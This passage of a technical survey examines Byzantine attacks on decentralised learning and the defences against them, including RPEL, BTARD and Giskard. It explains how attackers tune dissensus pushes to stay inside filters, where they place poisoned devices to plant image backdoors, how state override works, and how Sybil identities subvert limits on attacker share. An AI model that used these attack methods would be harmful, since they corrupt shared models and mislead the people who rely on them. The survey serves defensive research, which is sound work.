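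The spectral attack is harder to carry out because the attackers must know the layout of the whole honest subgraph and have a link to every device they want to influence. Gaucher and colleagues tested it on a network of two linked groups where the attackers met both conditions, and found it more damaging than dissensus or A Little Is Enough against three of the four rules they compared. They also warn that under the spectral and dissensus attacks, a change in training loss does not always come with a change in test accuracy, so they report both.

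### How a badly tuned attack flatters a defence

The size of the push matters as much as its direction. The table shows where honest devices that start at 1, 2, 3 and 4 end up after one round of the dissensus attack with two values of ε. Nearest-neighbour averaging discards the farthest of the four models that each device receives.

| Rule | ε = 1.5 | ε = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.4, 1.8, 3.2, 4.6 | 1.61, 2.20, 2.80, 3.39 |
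| Nearest-neighbour averaging | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.02, 1.76, 3.25, 3.99 |
| CS+ | 1.75, 2, 3, 3.25 | about the same |

The larger push drives the devices' values apart under plain averaging, but under nearest-neighbour averaging all four devices agree on the true mean after one round. The smaller push stays just inside the cut-off, and the values of the devices at the two ends barely move. CS+ gives nearly the same result for both pushes.

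A researcher who tested only ε = 1.5 would conclude that nearest-neighbour averaging is perfect. Gaucher and colleagues point out that, for trimming rules in general, an experiment in which the rule removes every false message measures only ordinary training without attackers. They therefore search, for each victim in each round, for the ζᵢ that puts the rule's output farthest from the true sum over the honest neighbours. By contrast, He and colleagues fixed ε in advance, at 0.05 in their averaging test and at 1.5 in the dumbbell experiment.

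Even the tuned attacks are not the worst possible. The search maximises the error of a single round in a direction chosen beforehand, and an attacker might do more damage over several rounds by causing a smaller error at first.

### Where the attackers sit

An attacker who can take over a fixed number of devices must also choose which ones. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) found that in earlier experiments, some researchers placed the Byzantine devices at random and others chose their positions by hand.

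Gabrielli and Tolomei score a placement of Byzantine devices by how much false influence reaches the honest devices during training. They assume plain averaging with a matrix W whose rows and columns each sum to one. Entry (i, k) of Wᵗ is the weight that a message from device k has at device i after t rounds. Their score, Byzantine Placement Influence, adds up these weights from all Byzantine devices over T rounds and averages the result over the honest devices. An attacker can compute it from the network's layout alone.

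Because the columns of W sum to one, each attacker's total influence on the network is exactly one for every t. The score excludes only the influence on Byzantine devices, so maximising the score means minimising the attackers' influence on themselves and each other. This favours attackers that are far apart and have many neighbours, since devices with many neighbours tend to give their own models little weight.

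There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five devices out of 50, so Gabrielli and Tolomei use a quick search that adds the most useful device one at a time. A second version then swaps single devices in and out until no swap raises the score. They tested both on six kinds of network with 50 devices, five of them Byzantine, over 30 rounds of training on MNIST. All devices had the same mix of digits and used plain averaging.

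In one test, the attackers planted a backdoor by training on images with a small white square in the corner, labelled as zeros. The table shows the percentage of other digits with the square that honest devices then misclassified as zeros. The spacing column is for MaxSpAN-FL, an earlier method that spreads the attackers out.

| Network | Random | Most neighbours | Spacing | Score with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
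| Ring of cliques | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly (densely linked groups) | 41.4 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free (a few large hubs) | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Uneven communities | 27.2 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Core and periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
| Links by physical distance | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

Taking over the best-connected devices works well on networks with hubs, while spacing the attackers out works well on networks without them. The score combines the two methods and does well on both kinds of network. In another test, where attackers added the same large vector to their models in every round, the optimised placements reduced accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for random ones. The score's lead over the better of the simple methods is less certain. On the scale-free network, for example, the 95 per cent interval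 around 59.5 extends more than ten points on either side, and each figure comes from only five runs.

The attackers' placement also mattered with a robust rule. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated the backdoor test with BALANCE, a rule from 2024 that accepts a neighbour's model if it is close enough to the device's own. They used the networks from BALANCE's original evaluation, with 20 devices and four attackers. Moving the attackers to the optimised positions raised the backdoor's success from 39.2 to 99.8 per cent on a random network, and from 16.0 to 82.4 per cent on a ring. In some cases, BALANCE did worse than plain averaging. But its tolerance was generous enough that a backdoor that changes the model only slightly would pass. A device accepted any model whose distance from its own was within 1.5 times its own model's length at the start, and about 0.9 times at the end. With a stricter rule,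 the attack's success might depend less on where the attackers are.

The score does not account for how taking over a device at a bottleneck can also lower μ₂ or split the honest subgraph, so the most harmful placement against a robust rule may differ from the one the score suggests. Devices could prevent the attacker from keeping a lasting position by contacting different, randomly chosen devices in every round.

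### Whether a server is safer

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, argue that decentralised training is weaker by design. (In federated learning, a server coordinates the training.) They give four reasons:

- With a server, one of n devices has an influence of about 1/n on the result. In a sparse network, it has an influence of one over the number of neighbours on each device it is linked to.
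- It can send each neighbour a different model.
- It can single out one victim, whereas a server gives everyone the same model.
- It sees its neighbours' individual models, which helps it to calculate an attack.

They demonstrate the danger with two attacks. In state override, the attacker calculates what each neighbour will receive from the others, cancels it, and adds a model of its own choice. This is the calculation behind 5v − 10 in the five-device example, done separately for each neighbour. The sandtrap attack cancels what a single victim receives, as dissensus does with ε = 1, and sends the other neighbours an ordinary-looking average that omits the victim's contribution.

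Raynal and colleagues tested state override and the sandtrap attack against ClippedGossip with eight honest devices and one attacker, dividing MNIST by digit. On a torus with a fixed threshold of 1, accuracy was 87.0 per cent without an attack. Under state override, all devices ended up with the attacker's model, whose parameters were all zero, and accuracy fell to 9.8 per cent. Under the sandtrap attack, the victim reached 9.2 per cent and the others 49.4 per cent. State override also spread the attacker's model to every device on a dumbbell, and it worked even faster with the oracle threshold. That threshold depends on how far apart the honest devices' models are, so an attacker who drives them apart also raises the limit on its own next message. At the start of training, the threshold was up to a thousand times its normal value.

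Raynal and colleagues say that their set-up meets all of ClippedGossip's assumptions. By later standards, however, neither network could be defended. Without the attacker, the torus leaves an honest subgraph with μ₂ = 2, and b is 1, so 2b reaches μ₂. On the dumbbell, the victim is the only bridge between two groups, so μ₂ is at most 1. The experiments show that ClippedGossip can fail completely on networks like these, but they provide little evidence about better-connected ones.

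On networks with 4b < μ₂, the guarantee for CS+ prevents an attacker from permanently isolating a victim or freely choosing the result during averaging. In training, the attacker can still favour one outcome or hold one device back, but only within the lasting error that the guarantee allows.

The guarantees are consistent with the comparison, since the one-third limit for gossip is still below the one-half limit with a server. Raynal and colleagues also found that under the dissensus attack with plain averaging, the honest devices disagreed most on a ring and least when all were linked, the layout that needs the most messages.

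The gap between decentralised and server-based learning can still be small in practice. In one test on a complete network, the attacker sent each device's own model back to it with a little noise added, and plain averaging did worse than a server under a matching attack. With the geometric median or ClippedGossip instead, accuracy stayed above 75 per cent and was very close to the server's. On a ring, the same two rules produced inaccurate models.

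The comparison also assumes that the server is honest, and it covers only gossip. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* that the difference in training protocol is more fundamental than the difference in network. They say that decentralised devices can solve one joint optimisation problem instead of aggregating separate models, and that this changes how well training resists attacks.

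## Random contacts in every round: RPEL

On a fixed network, an attacker who takes over a well-placed device keeps that position for the whole of training. If every device picks new contacts at random in each round, no position lasts. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, build a defence on this idea, called Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL). In each round, every honest device does the following:

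1. It takes its usual momentum step.
2. It picks s other devices at random and requests their models.
3. It combines these s models with its own, using a robust rule that can withstand up to b̂ Byzantine models among the s + 1.

### Epidemic Learning

RPEL adds a defence to *Epidemic Learning* (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023), which has none. In *Epidemic Learning*, each device sends its model to s random others in every round and averages the models it receives with its own. Random contacts speed up training because no bottleneck lasts. In the earlier network of two groups, one holding 0 and the other 1, a device with random contacts would receive about as many models from the other group as from its own.

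De Vos and colleagues trained 96 devices on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 rounds. Accuracy was 65.3 per cent with random contacts, 63.4 per cent on a fixed random network with the same number of links per device, and 61.8 per cent on an unlucky fixed network with only two links between its halves.

### Requesting models instead of receiving them

In Epidemic Learning, the sender chooses the recipients. If all devices follow the protocol, the load is fairly even. In simulations with 10,000 devices and s = 13, a device received fewer than 22 models in 99 per cent of rounds. But a Byzantine device can ignore the limit of s recipients and send its model to everyone. In a network of 100 devices with ten attackers and s = 15, each honest device would then receive 13 or 14 honest models per round and all ten Byzantine ones. With 100,000 devices, 10,000 attackers and s = 30, it would receive about 27 honest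 models and 10,000 Byzantine ones. De Vos and colleagues suggest that a busy device could stop accepting models after a certain number, but attackers could fill that quota by sending early.

Under RPEL, the recipient chooses which devices to request models from, so a Byzantine device can influence only the devices that happen to request its model. In the network of 100, each honest device requests an average of 1.5 Byzantine models per round. The attacker can still send a different model to each device that requests one.

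Random requests also reduce communication. If all 100 devices exchange models with each other, they send 9,900 models per round, compared with 1,500 under RPEL with s = 15. With 100,000 devices, they send about ten billion, compared with three million under RPEL with s = 30. The number of models sent per round falls from order n² to order n log n, because s needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

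### The effective adversarial fraction

A robust rule needs a limit on the number of Byzantine models it may face. On a fixed network, that limit depends on where the attackers are. With random contacts, it follows from the odds of the draw. If f of the n devices are Byzantine, an honest device picks its s contacts from n − 1 others, and the number of Byzantine ones among them, X, has a hypergeometric distribution:

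P(X = k) = C(f, k) · C(n − 1 − f, s − k) / C(n − 1, s),

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a.

The limit has to hold for every honest device in every round. With 100 devices, ten of them Byzantine, and 200 rounds, the honest devices make 90 × 200 = 18,000 draws. The table shows how often a draw with s = 15 contains many attackers.

| Byzantine contacts | Probability in one draw | Expected number in 18,000 draws |
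|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.0066 | 119 |
| 6 or more | 0.00066 | 12 |
| 7 or more | 0.000041 | 0.7 |
| 8 or more | 0.0000015 | 0.03 |

Seven Byzantine contacts may well occur once during training, but the chance of ever seeing eight is less than 3 per cent, so El Mrini and colleagues set b̂ = 7. Each device combines 16 models, including its own, so the largest Byzantine share it has to expect is 7/16, or about 0.44. El Mrini and colleagues call this share, b̂/(s + 1), the effective adversarial fraction. It is more than four times the true share of 10 per cent because it describes the worst draw of the whole training run.

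To find b̂ in practice, they simulate all the draws of a training run several times and take the largest number of Byzantine contacts that occurs. They then choose the smallest s for which the effective fraction is low enough for the rule. The result requires knowing f, or at least an upper bound on it. In this example, they set the limit at ten attackers. A draw with eight or more Byzantine contacts leaves no honest majority among the 16, and an eleventh attacker raises the expected number of such draws from 0.03 to 0.09.

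### Thirty contacts among 100,000 devices

El Mrini and colleagues claim that in a network of 100,000 devices, 10 per cent of them Byzantine, 30 random contacts per round are enough for every honest device to keep an honest majority through all 200 rounds. They base this on five simulations, but the probability can also be calculated directly. Each device combines its own model with those of its 30 contacts, so it loses its honest majority if at least 16 of them are Byzantine. The probability of this is about 3.6 in a billion. The 90,000 honest devices draw contacts 18 million times over 200 rounds, so the expected number of losses is about 0.07, and the claim holds with a probability of at least 93 per cent.

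In this passage, El Mrini and colleagues describe 10,000 corrupted devices among 100,000, which leaves 90,000 honest ones, but then refer to 80,000 honest devices. The figure of 10,000 corrupted devices must be right, because with 20,000 the expected number of losses would be more than 800.

Their simplest theorem asks for far more contacts. For a confidence of 99 per cent, it requires

s ≥ 30 · ln(4 · 200 · 90,000 / 0.01) + 2,

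which comes to 683 after rounding up. This theorem also guarantees that the effective fraction stays in proportion to the true one, which is more than an honest majority. A sharper condition in their appendix needs only 42 contacts for a majority, and the exact probabilities show that 34 are enough. The sharper condition also shows how slowly the requirement grows. For 100 devices with the same share of attackers it asks for 30 contacts, so a network a thousand times as large needs only 12 more.

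Training can still succeed after a device draws mostly Byzantine contacts in one round. In the next round the device draws new contacts, and its own corrupted model is only one of the 31 it combines. The convergence theorem does not cover this case, since it applies only if no device ever draws more than b̂ Byzantine contacts in a round.

### Combining the models

RPEL works with any rule that meets a condition from training with a server. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule F for n vectors (f, κ)-robust if, for every set S of n − f vectors,

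‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (mean squared distance of the vectors in S from x̄),

where x̄ is the average of the vectors in S. Whichever f vectors are Byzantine, the rule's squared error is then at most κ times the variance of the honest ones.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this with an example in which n − f vectors equal 0 and the other f vectors equal 1. The same argument shows that the constant ρ of a robust summation cannot be below 1.

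In their tests, El Mrini and colleagues first apply nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced, and then take a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Mixing replaces every vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself. MoNNA's nearest-neighbour averaging does this only for the device's own model. A server has no trusted model of its own, so it mixes all the vectors and then applies a robust rule to the results.

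In the five-device example with f = 1, mixing changes 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 2.5, since each has the other three as its nearest neighbours, and changes 100 to 27.25. The trimmed mean then removes the highest and lowest values and returns 2.5, the honest mean. Without mixing, it would return 3.

Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on MNIST with 17 devices, four of them Byzantine, and very different data on each device. Mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy under the worst of five attacks from 27 to 79 per cent. But it also worsens the proven value of κ in this setting, from about 3.9 to about 12, so these constants are a poor guide to how a rule performs in practice.

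### How far the theorem reaches

To prove that RPEL converges, El Mrini and colleagues use the (α, λ)-reduction from MoNNA's proof. A round has two sources of error. The rule makes an error governed by κ, and the honest models that a device happens to draw may not represent all the honest ones. The second error shrinks as the guaranteed number of honest models, ĥ = s + 1 − b̂, grows. The devices' disagreement falls in every round if

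κ + 1/ĥ < 1/6.

Here the rule aggregates s + 1 models, of which b̂ are Byzantine, so κ is at least b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂). This bound is below 1/6 only when the effective adversarial fraction is below one eighth, which is not the case in any of the main tests.

| Test | Byzantine devices | Contacts | Effective fraction | Smallest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 of 100 | 15 | 0.44 | 3.5 |
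| MNIST | 6 of 30 | 15 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 20 | 6 | 0.43 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 3 of 20 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The real limit is lower still, because no known rule has the smallest possible κ. With the constants that Allouah and colleagues prove for mixing followed by the trimmed mean, the effective fraction must stay below about 2 per cent. Even with an ideal rule, the theorem requires many more contacts than securing an honest majority would. For 100,000 devices with 10 per cent attackers, the sharper condition requires about 6,700 contacts to keep the effective fraction under one eighth.

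Much of this comes from the way the proof counts errors. It compares the results of two devices at a time and splits their difference into three parts, which produces the factor of 6. The distance of each device from the old honest mean is a better starting point, because the devices' spread around their new mean cannot be larger than their spread around the old one. This distance has only two parts, and the condition becomes

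√κ + 1/√ĥ < 1.

With an ideal rule and many contacts, RPEL could then withstand an effective fraction of up to one third, the classical limit for gossip. In the network of 100,000 devices, about 130 contacts would be enough. For mixing followed by the trimmed mean, the limit with proven constants would rise from about 2 to about 7 per cent. The guarantee would still not cover the three tests with few contacts, because their effective fractions are all above one third.

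Where the theorem does apply, the lasting error is of order

(b̂ + 1)/(s + 1) · ζ²,

where ζ² is the heterogeneity. El Mrini and colleagues point out that this matches the best possible order, (f/n)ζ², because b̂/(s + 1) is of the same order as f/n when s is large enough. With few contacts the difference is considerable: in the first MNIST test, the factor would be 8/16 instead of 1/10. The bound also leaves an error of order ζ²/(s + 1) when there are no attackers, whereas the theorem for Epidemic Learning has no lasting error.

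### Tests on images

El Mrini and colleagues assumed strong attackers. Before answering a request, the Byzantine devices see all the honest models the victim has received in that round and adapt their message to the rule in use. The attacks were sign flipping, Fall of Empires and A Little Is Enough.

On MNIST, RPEL reached high accuracy under all three attacks, both when 10 of 100 devices were Byzantine and when 6 of 30 were. On CIFAR-10, it came close to 75 per cent accuracy with 20 devices, three of them attackers, and only six contacts per device in each round. Contacting all 19 other devices took more than three times as many messages and gave no better accuracy. A test on handwritten characters, with 30 devices and three attackers, led to the same conclusions.

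The effective fractions make these results look more impressive than they are. In the network of 100, a draw contains at most two Byzantine models 83 per cent of the time, and a draw with seven is expected less than once in the whole run. The test therefore shows that a rule built for seven attackers works against one or two, even though, after mixing, the trimmed mean removes seven values at each end and averages only the middle two of 16. The CIFAR-10 test is harder, because an honest device draws all three attackers about once in 48 rounds, and they then make up three of its seven models. The data differed only mildly between devices in that test (a Dirichlet parameter of 10), but RPEL also did well in additional runs with parameters of 1 and 0.5. Each result comes from two or three runs.

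El Mrini and colleagues also compared RPEL with CS+, GTS and the adaptive version of ClippedGossip on fixed random networks, using the same number of messages. RPEL was more accurate, especially when devices had few contacts, and its advantage was clearest for the least accurate honest device. However, they configured the fixed-network rules for b̂ Byzantine neighbours. b̂ is the maximum over new draws in every round, whereas a fixed network draws each device's neighbours only once, so these rules probably clipped or discarded more than necessary. RPEL also used a different aggregation rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random contacts.

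### What random sampling assumes

RPEL needs a network in which every device can contact every other about equally easily. This is realistic for computers on the internet, but not for sensors with short-range radios. El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that rules for fixed networks suit such cases better.

The attackers must also have no control over the draws. If every device has a complete and correct list of the others, it can draw from that list. The list must not contain fake identities, since each one would raise the attackers' chances of being drawn. In a large network whose members come and go, devices usually rely on a peer-sampling service instead. *LIFT* (2026) describes such a service as giving each device a small, constantly refreshed and approximately uniform sample of the network, without any device having to know all the others. Devices typically build these samples by gossip,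 which Byzantine devices can join.

*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers can flood the service with their own identifiers, so that they appear in honest devices' samples far out of proportion to their numbers, or surround one device completely. A modest bias is enough to defeat RPEL. If attackers make up 10 per cent of 100,000 devices but fill 20 per cent of the places in the samples, the expected number of lost majorities with 30 contacts rises from 0.07 to more than 900.

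Belal and colleagues argue that existing sampling protocols that resist Byzantine devices were designed to spread messages, which only requires honest devices to stay connected in the long run. In training, a single round with too many Byzantine contacts can let in a poisoned model, which then spreads. BASALT, a leading protocol, limits the attackers' share only on average over the rounds. GRANITE's protocol keeps a record of every identifier a device has met, so an attacker gains less and less by repeating the same ones. It then estimates the Byzantine share of a sample and uses a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of unlikely draws, to set the threshold for CS+ or GTS. Belal and colleagues report that training still converged in experiments with up to 30 per cent Byzantine devices, although the guarantee for CS+ ends at one fifth even on a complete network. *AUPE* (2026)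 presents a protocol in which devices work together to correct the bias in their samples, with the help of trusted components.

RPEL assumes that all devices share a clock and that honest ones answer promptly, so a device can treat a missing answer as a sign of a Byzantine contact. Without a shared clock, a device could not tell a Byzantine contact from a slow honest one, and attackers could slow training down by delaying their answers. A MoNNA device handles this by going ahead without the last f models. An RPEL device that did the same with 15 contacts and b̂ = 7 would have nine models including its own, and seven of them could be Byzantine. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, by El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, studies Byzantine learning without a shared clock, but El Mrini and colleagues leave open the case of random requests without one.

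## Protocols that add verification to filtering

RPEL and the rules for fixed networks evaluate a model by its distance from other models. This distance doesn't show whether the sender computed the model honestly, so an attacker whose messages look plausible can push in the same direction throughout training. If the training data are public, devices can also repeat each other's computations and expel any device whose result was false. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a protocol called Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD).

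### One step of BTARD

All-Reduce protocols give every device the average of everyone's gradients without a server. In the version that BTARD adapts, each device averages one slice of the gradient for the whole group. BTARD replaces the average with a robust rule and adds checks. With n devices, a step goes as follows:

1. Each device computes a gradient on a batch of public data that a known random seed determines.
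2. It cuts the gradient into n slices and broadcasts a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that commits it to the contents. It then sends slice j to device j.
3. Device j combines the n versions of its slice, broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
4. The devices draw a shared random number, which selects m validators and a device for each of them to check. A validator recomputes that device's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own.
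5. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the others repeat the calculation and ban whichever of the two was wrong.

A device that makes a false accusation therefore loses its place. To draw the random number, each device broadcasts the hash of a random string and reveals the string only after every device has broadcast its hash. The combined strings give the number, so no attacker can control it or know in advance which devices will be checked.

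Step 3 uses CenteredClip, which clips differences as ClippedGossip does but measures them from a common centre, the point at which the clipped differences add up to zero. If five devices report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 and the threshold is 1, the centre is 3, because the clipped differences are −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1.

A Byzantine device could also falsify the slice it combines. If it reported 10 instead of 3, the clipped differences would add up to −3 instead of 0. For long slices, sending everyone all the differences would take too much communication, so the devices draw a random direction after the result is fixed, and each broadcasts a single number, the inner product of its clipped difference with that direction. These numbers must add up to zero. An accomplice could broadcast a false number to restore the sum, but a validator that recomputes the accomplice's gradient will detect the false number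 and can accuse both devices.

Some violations, such as sending bad data to just one device, leave no public evidence. In BTARD, the victim can then remove the sender but must leave too. Attackers can misuse this rule to remove honest devices, but they lose one attacker each time. If seven of 16 devices were attackers, they could remove seven honest devices this way, leaving two. Nine attackers could remove all seven honest devices, which is one reason BTARD needs an honest majority.

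### Why later punishment helps

The one-third limit for gossip arises because attackers can send different messages to different groups. In BTARD, devices sign their broadcasts, relay them through the network, and ban any device that signs two contradictory messages. All honest devices therefore act on the same evidence, as they would with a trusted server, where the limit is one half. Devices in a sparse gossip network have no such shared record of messages.

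Recomputation also removes the advantage of staying just inside a filter's cut-off, because it detects small deviations as reliably as large ones. An attacker escapes detection only if nobody checks its work. With 16 devices, seven of them attackers, and one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator picks a particular attacker in a given step is 9/256, or about 3.5 per cent. If all seven attack in every step, the validators need about 40 steps on average to find them all.

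A ban then stops further damage. In the five-device example with a fixed clipping threshold, the attacker raised the honest mean by 0.2 in every round until all values were close to 100. If one randomly chosen device could check another in each round, the attacker would be banned after about six rounds on average and would shift the mean by about 1.25.

The convergence theorem for BTARD rests on the same argument. Each attacker can break the rules only a limited number of times on average before an honest validator finds it, and each violation can do only limited damage. The total damage is therefore finite, and its average over a long training run tends to zero. For a loss that need not be convex, the number of steps needed to bring the gradient down to length ε is of order

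LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²),

where L limits how fast the gradient changes, Δ₀ is the excess loss at the start, σ² is the batch noise and δ is the Byzantine share. Only the last term comes from the attackers. Halving ε multiplies it by four but multiplies the middle term by 16, so at high accuracy the attackers hardly slow training down.

This version of the theorem does not use clipping. The right threshold depends on how many devices are attacking in a given step, which nobody knows, so the proof sets the threshold to infinity, which turns CenteredClip into plain averaging. The guarantee comes from the bans and from another check that starts a recomputation when most devices find a combined slice too far from their own.

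This verification requires everyone to have access to all the training data. If the data is private, a validator cannot repeat the calculation, and heterogeneity again causes an unavoidable error.

### Tests with almost half the devices Byzantine

Gorbunov and colleagues describe BTARD as allowing any Byzantine minority, but their convergence theorems require the attackers to number at most a tenth of the devices that are not validating. For 16 devices, that means one attacker. Their experiments used far larger shares of attackers, which behaved honestly at first and then all attacked in every step until the others banned them.

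| Task | Devices | Byzantine | Validators | Outcome with strong clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 16 | 3 | 1 | Recovered from every attack |
| CIFAR-10 images | 16 | 7 | 1 | Recovered from all but A Little Is Enough |
| CIFAR-10 images | 16 | 7 | 2 | Recovered from every attack |
| ALBERT-large language model | 16 | 7 | 1 | Recovered from the attacks tested |
| ALBERT-large language model | 64 | 31 | 4 | Banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps |

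In the main image tests, the bans were usually complete within 150 steps. With seven Byzantine devices, three robust rules that used a trusted server failed under most of the attacks: the original CenteredClip, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. Attacking only in every tenth step let the attackers stay longer but weakened their effect, and one validator was enough. The test with 64 machines is weaker evidence because it covers only two attacks, with one run each.

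With two validators among 16 devices, checking uses an eighth of the computing power. Clipping added less than 3 per cent to the time per step in the language-model test, and less than 4 per cent under attack. Each device sends data of order d + n² per step, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of devices. For 100 devices and ten million parameters, the n² term adds 10,000 numbers, whereas sending full gradients to everyone would take about a billion. Without attackers, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.6 percentage points lower with strong clipping than with plain averaging, and 0.1 points higher with weak clipping.

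### Giskard: a median of private values

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) deals with private data held on devices. Its protocol computes an approximate median of every parameter without revealing anyone's model. It relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into shares for the members of a committee. A few shares reveal nothing about the number, but members can reconstruct it by combining enough of them. Members can also add their shares of different numbers to get shares of the sum.

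The median is hard to compute in this form because it normally requires sorting. Giskard instead finds it by asking how many values are at or below a trial value:

1. Each device compares its own parameter with the trial value and answers 1 if it is at or below it, and 0 otherwise. It sends shares of this answer to a small committee.
2. The committee checks that the hidden answer b is 0 or 1 by computing b(1 − b) and revealing only that product. It replaces an invalid answer with 0.
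3. Committees add up their answers and pass shares of the totals up a tree to a root committee.
4. The root committee adds random noise, reveals the noisy total and moves the trial value up or down, halving the range of the search.

Ten such questions narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. The noise provides differential privacy, which guarantees that the published results depend only slightly on any one participant's data.

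The check in the second step limits each Byzantine device to changing the count by one, though it cannot determine whether an answer is true. If four honest devices hold 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fifth answers arbitrarily, the search without the noise always ends between 2 and 3, because the honest answers alone determine its direction outside that range. Giskard therefore does not need to identify Byzantine devices or see their data, but unlike BTARD it cannot stop them from sending false answers again in the next round.

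The median alone would withstand any Byzantine share below one half. Giskard's limit is one quarter, because the committees' secure calculations require fewer than a quarter of their members to be corrupt. Randomly selected committees will all meet this requirement with high probability if the overall Byzantine share is somewhat below a quarter. The noise also shifts the counts, which reduces the tolerance.

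Even below the limit, the median may differ from the mean. For a single parameter, Touat and colleagues bound the difference from the honest mean, without noise, by √κ₀ standard deviations of the honest values plus half the search precision, where

κ₀ = (n − f)/(⌈n/2⌉ − f)

for n devices, f of them Byzantine. With 24 attackers among 100 devices, √κ₀ is about 1.7. With none it is still 1.4.

### What Giskard costs

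Touat and colleagues calculated the communication needed in networks of up to a million devices from the messages that each part of the protocol requires. They did not run a network of that size. With 10 per cent of the devices Byzantine, the busiest device sends and receives 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 devices and 1.99 terabytes, about five times as much, in a network of a million.

These figures are only for the median of a single number with ten questions. At one gigabit per second, a device needs more than four hours to transfer 1.99 terabytes. Transfer time is proportional to the number of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would take about 500 years per aggregation. Generating the privacy noise in the root committee accounts for nearly nine tenths of the load.

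The data load also rises steeply as the Byzantine share approaches one quarter, because only large committees are safe at that level. In the network of a million, it rises from 146 gigabytes with 5 per cent attackers to 3.09 petabytes with 20 per cent. Compared with using one committee for everything, Giskard cuts the busiest device's load by a factor of 722 with 1 per cent attackers, but only by a factor of about 14 with 20 per cent.

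Touat and colleagues tested accuracy without the cryptography. They used 100 devices, 25 of them Byzantine, exactly the share at which the guarantee ends. The table shows the highest accuracy reached under the Fall of Empires attack, in per cent. CAF reweights models according to their covariance, which takes too much computation to do on secret shares.

| Data | Dirichlet α | Giskard's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
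|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 96 | 97 | 99 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 18 | 47 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 57 | 48 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 21 | 26 | 59 |

The median works on simple images when data differ moderately across devices, but fails when they differ greatly. The attackers in this test could see all the honest models, which Giskard would hide from them, so the test is harsher than the protocol's threat model.

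Giskard does better when privacy must also be protected. The usual alternative is for each device to add noise to its own model before sending it, which spreads the honest models out and makes malicious ones harder to detect. Touat and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal levels of privacy in a simulation with 11,850 devices, 24 per cent of them Byzantine, and Giskard was more accurate in 11 of 12 settings. Under the Fall of Empires attack with a very weak privacy guarantee (ε = 100), Giskard reached 63.1 per cent accuracy, against 16.0 per cent for CAF with noise added to each model.

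### Sybil attacks

A limit of one quarter or one half on the share of Byzantine devices assumes that each participant counts once. Sybil attacks, which John Douceur described in 2002, break that assumption. If a hundred honest devices take part and anyone can register freely, an attacker with a single laptop can register 101 identities and hold the majority, so no such limit offers any protection.

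Limits on Byzantine weight also fail when an attacker can create many false identities. The Metropolis-Hastings rule limits the weight of each neighbour, but a device with four honest neighbours and 16 false ones may still give the false ones 16/21 of the total weight. A protocol therefore has to control who may join or make each identity hard to create.

In BTARD, a newcomer starts out untrusted. It computes gradients like everyone else, but the others use them only to check its work, and it cannot combine slices or act as a validator. It becomes trusted after randomly chosen validators have approved T of its gradients, and a single missing or false gradient gets it banned. The group considers at most half as many newcomers as it has trusted members, and the rest wait in a queue.

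This makes it pointless to spread one computer over several identities. If an attacker divides its time equally between two identities and T is 10, each passes all its checks with probability 1/1024, so the attacker gets 0.002 trusted identities on average, compared with one if it does all the work for a single identity. The tolerable share of attackers is therefore measured in computing power instead of identities. It has to stay slightly below one half, because attackers can approve each other without doing the work and use the time saved to support extra identities.

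However, a banned attacker can return under a new name after another trial period, so the number of violations is no longer finite and the convergence theorem does not apply. With 64 devices and four validators, collecting ten approvals takes about 160 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues call the scheme a heuristic and recommend a trial period long enough for training to recover between attacks.

Giskard has no comparable procedure. It assumes a fixed group whose members have verified cryptographic keys, and it builds the committee tree only once. It also assumes that the attacker chose which devices to corrupt before the protocol began. An attacker who could choose them afterwards would need to corrupt only a quarter of the root committee.

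### What public training runs have done

Several projects have trained large language models on computers that different people contribute over the internet. The simplest defence is to admit only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, were both trained this way.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters whose training was open to any contributor. The contributors' untrusted computers only generated answers to mathematics and programming problems. A trusted cluster then used those answers to train the model, so contributors never sent gradients or models.

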